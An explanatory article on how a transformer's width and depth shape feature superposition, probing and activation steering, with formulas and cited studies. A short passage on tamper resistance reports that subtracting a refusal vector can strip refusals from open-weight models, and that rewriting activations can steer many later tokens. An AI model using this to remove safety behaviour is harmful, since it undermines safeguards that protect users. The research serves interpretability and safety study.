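# How a language model's width and depth affect how well its internals can be controlled

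## Width, depth and what it means to control a model's internals

Most large language models, including the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, are transformers, a type of neural network. Before training a transformer, its designers choose how many numbers it will use to represent each piece of text (its width), how many layers will process those numbers (its depth), and how each layer will divide its work among parallel units called attention heads. They base these choices mostly on speed, cost and accuracy.

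The choice of width and depth also matters to anyone who wants to supervise a model through its internals. Researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They can then look for concepts in the activations and edit them mid-computation to change what the model does. How cleanly such an edit works may depend on the model's width, which sets how many dimensions the activations have, and on its depth, which limits how many layers come after the edit.

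### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network, which takes in a text and predicts what comes next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix holds a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and the network starts by replacing each token in the text with its vector.

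From there each token has a running vector of length d, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any point the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

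A layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between tokens. Each head multiplies a token's residual vector by a small matrix to get a short "value" vector, often of only 64 or 128 numbers. It then works out how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, averages the value vectors with those weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that stretches it back to length d. The heads in a layer run side by side and their outputs add up. The second part, the feed-forward block, handles each token separately. It expands the vector, usually to 4d numbers, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back down to d. If h is the residual vector before a layer, and f(h) is everything the layer's heads and feed-forward block compute from it, the vector afterwards is

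h′ = h + f(h).

A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

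Width, written d, is the number of coordinates in the residual stream, also called the hidden size or model dimension. Depth, written L, is the number of layers an activation passes through in one forward pass. A bottleneck is any point where information has to pass in fewer dimensions or in a restricted form. An attention head is a bottleneck because it reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to 64 or 128. The residual stream is also a bottleneck relative to the feed-forward layers it connects. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 times as many feed-forward neurons before that point as the stream has dimensions, and about 100 times as many after it. Text is the narrowest of these bottlenecks, since a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries fewer than 16 bits, while a vector of 512 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 8,192.

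### What width and depth cost

The usual rule for counting parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In a standard layer the attention heads together need four matrices of size d × d: three to read from the stream and one to write back. The feed-forward block needs two more, each with 4d² entries. That makes 12d² per layer, and for the whole network

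N ≈ 12 L d²,

leaving out the embedding and output matrices. Depth enters once and width enters squared, so doubling the width costs as many parameters as quadrupling the depth. The price in computation is about the same, because a forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, plus a usually smaller amount that grows with the length of the text.

For example, Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers and a width of 2,048. It belongs to a set of open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained specifically for research. The formula gives 12 × 24 × 2,048², or 1,207,959,552 parameters, and the published count is 1,208,602,624. The missing 643,072 are biases and normalisation weights, which Kaplan and colleagues left out as too small to matter. A 12-layer model with the same count would need twice the d², so its width would be 2,048 × √2, or about 2,900.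 A model with half the width, 1,024, would need 96 layers.

The rule is inaccurate for very small models, where the vocabulary matrices it ignores contain nearly all the parameters. A table in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that the rule leaves out 94% of the parameters, counting the output matrix, in a model with 3 layers and width 96, and 8% in one with 30 layers and width 1,504. The rule also fails when designers abandon the standard proportions. It predicts 11.7 billion parameters for the largest Gemma 2 model, but *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) reports 26.0 billion. Most of the difference comes from unusually large feed-forward blocks.

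The table below gives the shapes of four model families that researchers often use for experiments on internals. The GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 figures are from the papers already named. The figures for Meta's Llama 2 are from *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023). For the two larger Llama 2 models, they match copies of two configuration files, Hugging Face's *Llama-2-13b-hf / config.json* and *Platypus2-70B / config.json*.

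| Model | Layers (L) | Width (d) | d ÷ L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 12 | 768 | 64 |
| GPT-2 345M | 24 | 1,024 | 43 |
| GPT-2 762M | 36 | 1,280 | 36 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 48 | 1,600 | 33 |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 85 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 64 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 43 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 128 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 80 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 128 |
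| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 142 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 128 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 128 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 4,608 | 100 |

Width and depth usually grow together within a model family. Llama 2 70B is twice as wide as Llama 2 7B and two and a half times as deep, so if it responds differently to an edit, we cannot tell from this comparison whether width, depth or overall size is responsible.

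The Pythia models include a few cleaner pairs. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 16 heads, but the 1.4B model is twice as wide. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and 32 heads, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but differ in depth, with 16 and 24 layers, although the number of heads changes too. Biderman and colleagues trained all of these models on the same data in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences between them. However, the models in each pair have different parameter counts. Holding the count fixed would require something like the 12-layer and 24-layer models of the worked example, trained side by side.

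### Features, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually model a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, as a direction in the residual stream. If u is a unit vector in the direction for "positive sentiment", its dot product with an activation h measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding αu to h raises that measurement by exactly α. Models appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap (called superposition), so changing one feature tends to change others slightly. Treating features as directions is a working assumption, and Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, cites earlier studies that found some features encoded non-linearly or spread over several dimensions.

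A steering vector is a vector added to a model's residual stream during a forward pass to change its behaviour. Researchers commonly compute one from contrasting prompts. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, used multiple-choice questions such as "Can you help me steal money?", with one answer that refuses and one that complies. They ran the model on each question once with each answer and recorded the residual stream at the last token, at every layer. The last token is a natural choice because attention can bring in information from all the tokens before it. At each layer, they subtracted the complying activation from the refusing one for each pair, then averaged the differences over all pairs to get a refusal vector. To steer the model, they picked a layer and added its vector at every token position.

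*AutoLexSteer* (2026) writes the general form compactly. With P and N the sets of positive and negative prompts,

v = (mean of h over P) − (mean of h over N), and h′ = h + αv.

The multiplier α sets the dose, which is the length of the added vector. The effect of a dose depends on the length of the activation h, since the same vector can overwhelm a short activation and barely change a long one.

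Researchers vary every part of this method. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common versions, from Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, to Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts only the individual attention heads whose activations best separate true statements from false ones. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes both the difference of means and another option, which is to train a linear classifier to tell the positive activations from the negative ones and use its weights as the vector.

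All of these methods depend on the quality of the contrast between positive and negative prompts. *AutoLexSteer* warns that if the positive prompts are also longer or phrased differently, the vector picks up those differences along with the concept. The format of the training examples matters too. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites earlier work in which vectors made from multiple-choice answers carried over only partly to free writing.

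Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, describes an early steering experiment on the smallest GPT-2. He and his colleagues coined the term "steering vector" in 2022, at first to mean a vector that makes a frozen model reproduce one exact sentence. They found such vectors for positive and negative restaurant reviews, averaged each group, and took the difference. They then added multiples of this difference while the model was reproducing "the desserts were very bland." Adding 0.5 or 1.0 times the difference changed nothing, but adding 1.5 times produced "the desserts were very tasty." Steering a favourable review the other way worked less well. Small multiples left "The taste is excellent!" unchanged, and a larger one turned it into "the taste is bitter and bitter", which reversed the sentiment but also began to damage the grammar. Such damage is a side effect, meaning any change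 other than the intended one.

A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody has thought to look for, which the contrast recipe cannot do. It is a separate network trained on a model's recorded activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the nonzero ones. Each entry in the list, called a feature, has its own direction in the residual stream, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that make it nonzero. They can then raise or lower the entry and use the decoder to convert that into a change in the residual stream. In 2024 Anthropic did this publicly with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" kept bringing the bridge into its answers.

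### Four meanings of "controllable"

People can mean different things when they call a model's internals controllable, and changing the model's width or depth could improve one kind of control while worsening another.

They may mean that features are readable, in the sense that an observer can tell accurately from the activations whether a feature is present. One way to measure this is to project the activations onto the steering direction and compare the distance between the positive and negative examples with their spread.

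Controlling a model's internals may mean that the model is steerable, so that changing a feature has a predictable result and few side effects. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures predictability as a slope. For each prompt, it takes the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracts its score for the answer that does not. It then averages these differences over prompts and fits a straight line of the average against steering strength. A steep line means that stronger steering reliably produces more of the behaviour. The slope does not measure side effects, so Billa also ran the steered model on 50 unrelated prompts and measured how much its predictions changed.

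Billa's experiments on Gemma 2 2B show that a feature can be readable from a model's activations without being steerable there. In one task, the model continued sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". A small non-linear network could recover the right next word from the activations at layer 5 with 91% accuracy. Applying the model's own output matrix to the activations recovered nothing through layer 15, and reached 60% only at layer 20. Adding a difference-of-means vector at the middle layer had essentially no effect on the answer, but adding one at late layers did. The information was present early, but not yet in a form that adding a vector could steer. These tasks were factual completions judged on a single next token, and the pattern does not necessarily hold for broader behaviours. In a small Llama 3.2 model, Billa found that a refusal direction separated the examples almost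 perfectly at the middle layer and steered well from there.

A third possible meaning of control is tamper resistance, the model's ability to withstand unauthorized changes, such as someone downloading the weights to strip out refusals. A fourth is inspectable reasoning. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may answer 408 immediately, or it may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. Anyone can check the written steps without a probe or an autoencoder, provided that the answer depends on them. Depth matters here because it limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can complete before it has to write something down. Researchers call this limit opaque serial depth.

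Steerability and tamper resistance can conflict. A developer can add a refusal vector to make a model more cautious, and an attacker can subtract the same vector to make it less cautious. The attacker may even have the easier job in the Llama 2 chat models, since Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at all three sizes, though they tested only that one behaviour. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) found that an attacker who could rewrite the activations of a single token could control up to about 100 of the tokens that followed. This maximum grew roughly in proportion to width, although the models also differed in overall size.

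How much the conflict matters depends on who can access the residual stream. A company that offers a model only through a text interface can reserve steering for its own use, whereas one that publishes the weights lets anyone steer the model. Some systems fall in between because they feed images or retrieved documents into the model directly as vectors. Fort points out that whoever controls the source of those vectors can also write to the activations.

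## How width sets the overlap between features

A residual stream of width d can hold at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. If a model stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and the width limits how small the overlap can be.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Much of the theory comes from a small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to squeeze it into d numbers, with d smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

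h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so h corresponds to a residual stream vector and d to the width. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared error between x and x′ small, counting errors more heavily on features the researchers marked as important.

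In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU learned only as many features as it had dimensions.

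*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example of why overlap is worthwhile when features are rarely on. Two on–off features share a single dimension. The first pushes h up by 1 and the second pushes it down by 1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless both features are on, in which case they cancel out and both readings are wrong. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, this happens p² of the time, so the expected total squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always outputting zero for the second gives an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 it reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

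The ReLU is essential for recovering both features. The best linear readout of h explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are, but adding a ReLU to the readout recovers them almost perfectly. A researcher who trained a linear probe on this network might therefore wrongly conclude that it had stored both features badly.

With more features, training has to balance two costs. For the version without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as roughly

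Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out and the second is the cost of letting them overlap. In this version it never pays to store more than d features. The ReLU makes overlap cheaper. If only one feature is active, a negative overlap costs nothing, because the ReLU sets the unwanted reading to zero, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive readings too. What remains is mostly the cost of several features being active at once, which happens less often the rarer they are.

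### The smallest possible overlap

Geometry limits how far apart the directions can be. Take n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, and write out the n × n table of their dot products. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n. The table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which also add up to n, and the squares of d numbers with a fixed sum are smallest when the numbers are equal. The squares of all the entries in the table therefore add up to at least n²/d. Taking away the n ones on the diagonal leaves n(n − d)/d, spread over n(n − 1) entries. So the average squared overlap is at least

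(n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

The largest overlap, in absolute value, must be at least the square root of the minimum average squared overlap, a result called the Welch bound. In the pentagon, with n = 5 and d = 2, the average squared overlap equals this minimum, 0.375. The overlap is 0.31 between neighbouring corners and −0.81 between the others.

When features far outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap between features is at least about 1/√d, where d is the model's width. This minimum is 0.044 for Pythia 70M, which has a width of 512, and 0.016 for Pythia 6.9B, which has a width of 4,096. The square of the minimum is inversely proportional to width, so eight times the width gives an eighth of the squared value. This overlap is one source of side effects in steering.

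Randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of about 1/d. When there are many more features than dimensions, training can't reduce the average much below this, though it can determine which features overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that all pairs can exactly meet the Welch bound only if there are no more than d(d + 1)/2 features. That limit is 131,328 at a width of 512 and about 8.4 million at 4,096. If we accept somewhat larger overlaps, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with width.

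### The inverse-width law

If overlap is the main source of a model's errors, the errors should also fall as 1/d. Liu and colleagues tested this by training toy models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Some features occurred much more often than others, as words do in real text.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the directions for the others shrank towards zero. They call this weak superposition. They then reversed the setting, so that each step pushed every direction towards length 1. The network now represented all the features with overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition.

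Under weak superposition, most of the loss came from features that the network left out, so how quickly the loss fell with width depended on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall as 1/d^(α−1), where d is the width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would cut the loss by only about 13%. Under strong superposition, doubling the width roughly halved the loss, whether feature frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law or linearly. Models with strong superposition also had lower losses than models of the same width with weak superposition.

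The 1/d rule has an exception for rare features, because only about d²/2 features can have overlaps near the minimum, and the most frequent ones take those places. The rest share the remaining space, where their overlaps with each other can stay large as width grows. When frequencies are very uneven (exponent α above about 1.5), these rare features dominate the loss, which then falls as 1/d^(2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues expect the ordinary 1/d rule in language models, because token frequencies have an exponent close to 1. But if language models also treat rare features this way, a concept that seldom appears in the training data could keep large overlaps even in a wide model.

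Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open-weight models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which has one row per token. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. They also measured each model's loss on several datasets and fitted it as

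loss = C/d^a + a constant,

where the constant depends on the dataset and model family and covers, among other things, the part of language that no model could predict. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Earlier scaling results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06.

These measurements concern tokens in the output layer. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis didn't cover intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for abstract concepts such as refusal or sentiment. Random directions would also follow the 1/d rule, so the match in overlaps shows only that the models spread their token directions fairly evenly.

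The loss exponent doesn't isolate the effect of width either, because the wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues suggest that one part of the loss depends on width and another on depth, and that designers increase width and depth together in a way that keeps the two parts similar in size. If so, a fit against width alone would give an exponent near 1 even though depth caused part of the improvement.

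### A critical width

Width can also determine how many features a network represents. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 features that were all equally important and equally common, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, training still split the features into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and the other with directions of almost zero length, meaning the network had dropped them. Wider networks kept more features, and networks beyond a critical width kept all of them.

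The explanation depends on crosstalk, the noise that other active features add when the network reads one of them. Each active feature contributes its own strength multiplied by its overlap with the feature being read. Guo and colleagues approximate the total as a random variable with mean zero and variance

Eᵣ × (v̄² + σ²) × (r − d)/(d(r − 1)).

Here r is the number of features the network represents, and Eᵣ is the number active on the current input. Each active feature adds a separate contribution, so the variance grows in proportion to Eᵣ. The second factor is the average squared strength of an active feature, where v̄ is the mean strength and σ² is its variance. In these experiments the strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 2, so this factor is 4/3. The last factor is the smallest possible average squared overlap among r directions, from the Welch calculation, and is close to 1/d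 when r is much larger than d.

Suppose a network represents all 10,000 features and 50 of them are active. The formula gives crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.35 at a width of 512 and 0.10 at a width of 4,096. Active features have an average strength of 1, so in the narrower network an inactive feature can easily appear to be active at about a third of that strength, before the bias and ReLU remove some of the noise.

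Leaving a feature out causes an error that depends on how often the feature occurs and has nothing to do with width. Including it causes crosstalk, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width. The two costs are about equal at a critical width of order

E log(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. With E = 50 and n = 10,000, this comes to 265, multiplied by a constant that depends on how much feature strengths vary. Raising n to a million would increase it only to 495, while doubling E to 100 would increase it to 461. The number of features active at once therefore matters far more than the total number. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering a mostly-zero signal from a small number of measurements.

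Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and adding width reduces it only slowly. Well above the critical width, doubling the width halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it. When some features are more common than others, the critical width is larger, because the network adds the rarest ones last. Common features also take up more of the available space and have less crosstalk.

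The evidence from language models is still indirect. Guo and colleagues cite distillation experiments by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width that followed the same formula, the narrow models' loss reached a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features. But researchers haven't agreed on how many features a real language model has, or how many are active on a typical token, so they can't use the formula to tell whether a given model is above or below its critical width.

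### Does a wider model have cleaner features?

If two models represent the same features, the wider one's features should overlap less. But a wider model may also represent more features. When Elhage and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions in their toy model, it learned twice as many features, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. This held as long as there were many more features available than dimensions. They left open whether superposition in real networks would disappear with enough scale, stay constant or increase.

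In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, features per dimension rose with width, peaked around the critical width and then fell. We can work out from their formula what this does to crosstalk. If a network represents r of the n features and all are equally common, an average of Er/n of the represented features are active at once. Putting this into the formula gives a variance of about

(E/n) × (v̄² + σ²) × (r/d − 1).

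Below the critical width, widening the network makes each reading noisier, even though any two features overlap less on average. This is because the network adds features faster than dimensions, and more features are active at the same time. Extra width makes the readings cleaner only once the network has run out of new features to represent.

Some real features are more common than others, which probably helps wider models reduce crosstalk. If a wider model adds mostly rare features, the number active at once will grow more slowly than the total. Going from a width of 512 to 4,096 divides the average squared overlap by eight. If the number of active features doubled over that range, the crosstalk variance would fall to a quarter of its earlier value, but if that number grew eightfold, the variance would not change. The effect of width on crosstalk therefore depends on how many features are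 active per token at each width, which the output-layer measurements don't cover.

The number of active features that a simple linear reading can tolerate also depends on whether we care about average or worst-case errors. On average, errors from different features partly cancel, so this number grows in proportion to width. In the worst case, the errors all have the same sign and add up. If the largest overlap is μ and k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, the reading can be wrong by up to about kμ. With overlaps at the Welch bound, keeping this error below 0.5 allows about 11 active features at a width of 512 and 32 at 4,096, which is less than three times as many features for eight times the width.

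This guarantee comes from one simple way of bounding the error, but Shi and colleagues describe a more general result by Garg and colleagues (2026). For a single linear map to read back every combination of k active features, the model needs a width nearly proportional to k². More elaborate decoders, which search for the smallest set of features that explains an activation, can work with a width of about k log(n/k). Linear probes are simple and popular, but they need more width than these decoders to be reliable on every input.

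Worst cases matter because an attacker can look for them. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy model with input changes no larger than a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Wider models may be no harder to attack in this way if they fill their extra dimensions with new features.

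All of these comparisons let the parameter count grow with width. In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) considers models with the same parameter count, so a model twice as wide has a quarter as many layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a transformer's shape this way has little effect on its performance. Katta assumes that two models with equal performance on the same data have learned the same features. If each model divides those features evenly among its layers, each layer of the wider model must hold four times as many features in twice as many dimensions. The wider model would then have twice as many features per dimension, and therefore more superposition.

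For example, Pythia 1.4B has 24 layers and could be compared with a 6-layer model twice as wide, with 4,096 dimensions. If both had learned 24 million features, Katta's method would assign 1 million to each layer of the deeper model and 4 million to each layer of the wider one. The deeper model would then have about 490 features per dimension in each layer, and the wider one about 980.

Katta presents this as a puzzle for the theory. How rare a feature is depends on the data, and rarity limits how tightly a model can pack its features, so one model shouldn't be able to pack the same features twice as tightly as the other. He concludes that superposition within a layer can't be the full explanation if models with equal performance always learn the same features. He offers no experiment to decide between the two assumptions.

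The argument is weakest where it divides features among layers, because a feature can stay in the residual stream long after the layer that wrote it. If most features persist through most of the network, both models have to hold nearly all 24 million at once. The deeper model would then have about 11,700 features per dimension and the wider one half as many, which reverses Katta's result. Testing whether features persist this way would require training two such models on the same data and measuring how many features are present at each layer and how long they last.

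Developers also have little commercial reason to leave extra dimensions empty. Liu and colleagues found that superposition lowers the loss at a given width, and they suggest encouraging it so that smaller models can match larger ones. A developer who widened a model to get cleaner features would have to give up some of that benefit or reduce overlap another way, such as with sparse weights or expert layers that activate only part of the network for each token.

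### Computing with overlapping features

A transformer has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and this can take much more width than storing them. Theorists often use logical AND as a test case. For example, a layer might need to compute "is in French and about music" from the on-off features "is in French" and "is about music".

Shi and colleagues describe a lower bound by Adler and Shavit (2024). If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store any of F on–off features in a number of dimensions proportional to log F. Adler and Shavit asked how wide a network must be if, with suitable weights, it can compute any ordered list of F such ANDs. The weights have to specify which list it is, and there are so many possible lists that this takes about F log F bits. A layer of width d has about d² weights. If the number of layers and the precision of each weight are fixed,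 the width must therefore be at least about

√(F log F).

Ignoring constant factors, storing a million ANDs takes about 20 dimensions, while a network that can compute any list of a million ANDs needs a width of about 4,500. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network whose width is close to this minimum when at most two input features are active.

Under the same bound, a network of width d can compute at most about d²/log d ANDs of this kind. Going from a width of 512 to 4,096 raises that limit about 48-fold, or sixfold per dimension, so a wider model can pack more features into each dimension. Adding layers also raises the limit, because the bound depends on the number of weights. Katta makes the related point that a model's capacity to compute depends on its parameters, while its capacity to represent features depends on its neurons.

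The bound applies to networks that must handle any list, and a single fixed task can need much less width. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed this for computing the AND of every pair among n features. In their construction, each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are on. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features. Other active pairs add noise, but the average keeps it small if few features are on. When the input features overlap, a width of about √n is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the required accuracy.

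This is an upper bound on the required width, and it is of little use for networks of realistic size. When the inputs don't overlap, the bound grows only as the eighth power of log n, but for a million features that power is already about 25 billion.

Noise also builds up when one such computation feeds into another. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with a layer that reduces the noise in the features, which doubles the network's depth. Their argument for deep networks is only a proof sketch, but it suggests that a model might have to use some of its layers to correct the noise that overlap causes.

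It is less clear how often training produces this kind of computation. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which would take 200 neurons if features didn't share them. When the features were rare enough, every neuron helped compute many of them. Braun and colleagues (2025) later trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage disappeared when they removed an unintended linear component from the task.

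Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the corrected task. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handled all the features approximately. The training objective can therefore determine whether a network of a given width shares neurons between features or drops some features.

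Even without training, wide layers contain many combinations of features. Hänni and colleagues showed that a suitable random layer makes the AND of every pair of features readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√d. A probe could find "French and about music" in such a layer even if no later part of the network uses it. A probe can read these unused combinations more accurately in a wider layer, which is another reason a readable feature may not be steerable.

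## What an added vector does in a wider model

Adding a steering vector changes the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. The typical overlap shrinks as a model gets wider, so steering might change unrelated features less, but this depends largely on how long the added vector has to be.

### The side effect of one vector

Suppose a developer steers along a unit vector v, and w is the unit direction of some other feature. After steering, the reading of that other feature is

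w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v).

It changes by α times the overlap between the two directions, while the reading along v itself changes by the full α.

For unrelated features, the overlap is typically about 1/√d, so the side effect is about α/√d, up for some features and down for others. With α = 3.2, it is 0.1 at a width of 1,024 and 0.05 at a width of 4,096. The squared side effects on n unrelated features add up to about α²n/d. If a model four times as wide also stores four times as many features, each feature moves half as far, but the total squared side effect stays the same.

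Related concepts may overlap because of what they mean, and a wider model won't necessarily separate them. If "sadness" and "despair" had an overlap of 0.5 in both models, steering along one with α = 3.2 would move the other by 1.6. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) notes that steering can move concepts entangled with the target but may leave concepts nearly perpendicular to the steering vector unchanged.

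### How long the vector has to be

The side effect halved in this example because the dose was the same in both models. Activations may be longer in a wider model, though, simply because they have more coordinates. Suppose the coordinates have a typical size of 1 at every width. An activation then has length √d, and a dose equal to a fixed share c of that length is c√d. Its typical side effect is

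c√d × 1/√d = c,

which does not depend on width.

| | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an activation | 32 | 64 |
| Typical overlap | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Side effect when α is 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| α when the dose is 10% of the activation's length | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Side effect of that 10% dose | 0.10 | 0.10 |

These figures are arithmetic, not measurements. They assume unrelated directions and coordinates of typical size 1.

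One reason to fix the share is that attention heads and feed-forward blocks usually rescale the residual vector to a standard length before they use it, so their response depends on how much of the activation the added vector makes up. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the model's output stops depending on the prompt, because almost nothing is left after rescaling except the direction of v. In their experiments on language models, the loss levelled off at large α, as the proof predicts.

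Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model that looks up a vector for each context and multiplies it by an output matrix. When α, the multiplier on the added vector, is small, the increase in loss is roughly proportional to α², so doubling α roughly quadruples the increase. They found the same U-shaped curve around α = 0 in eleven language models. Width does not appear in their formula. If the simplified model has learned its training data perfectly, the effect of a difference-of-means vector depends only on α and on how likely each next token was after the positive and negative prompts. However, α multiplies the raw difference, whose length can vary between models, so the same α can add a longer vector in one model than in another.

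A side effect of 0.1 may also matter less in the wider model if features there are normally stronger. Suppose 64 features are active, all equally strong and nearly perpendicular. Each needs a strength of 4 to produce an activation of length 32, and a strength of 8 to produce one of length 64. The side effect then falls from 2.5% of a feature's normal strength to 1.25%. If the wider model has 256 active features instead, each has a strength of 4 and the side effect stays at 2.5%. But then the developer might not need the larger dose, because active features are normally no stronger than in the narrower model.

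### What width requires when training a steering vector

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) studies steering vectors that developers train instead of computing them by averaging over prompts. Training adjusts the direction v and the multiplier α together while the model's weights stay frozen. The paper's mathematical analysis lets the width grow without limit, holds the depth fixed, and assumes that the activations' coordinates stay the same size.

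The paper's definition of stable training requires the coordinates of αv, like those of the activation, to stay the same size as the model gets wider. The length of αv must then grow as √d, which keeps its share of the activation fixed. The requirement is an assumption, so it supports a fixed share as a sensible default but does not show that a fixed share steers best.

The condition leads to rules for the training settings. Bao and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients so that each step changes a trained number by roughly the learning rate. For both α and v to keep learning, the product of their learning rates has to stay constant as width changes. The usual random initialisation gives v coordinates of about 1/√d. Bao and colleagues therefore recommend a learning rate proportional to 1/√d for v, and a learning rate and starting value proportional to √d for α. Going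 from a width of 1,024 to 4,096 would halve the learning rate for v and double both settings for α.

Bao and colleagues tested many settings on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-32B. The best results came from a starting α above √d and a higher learning rate for α than for v. These results agree with the general advice but do not test the square-root rule, because they kept the learning rate for v at 0.04 in all three models, and the models also differ in depth and training.

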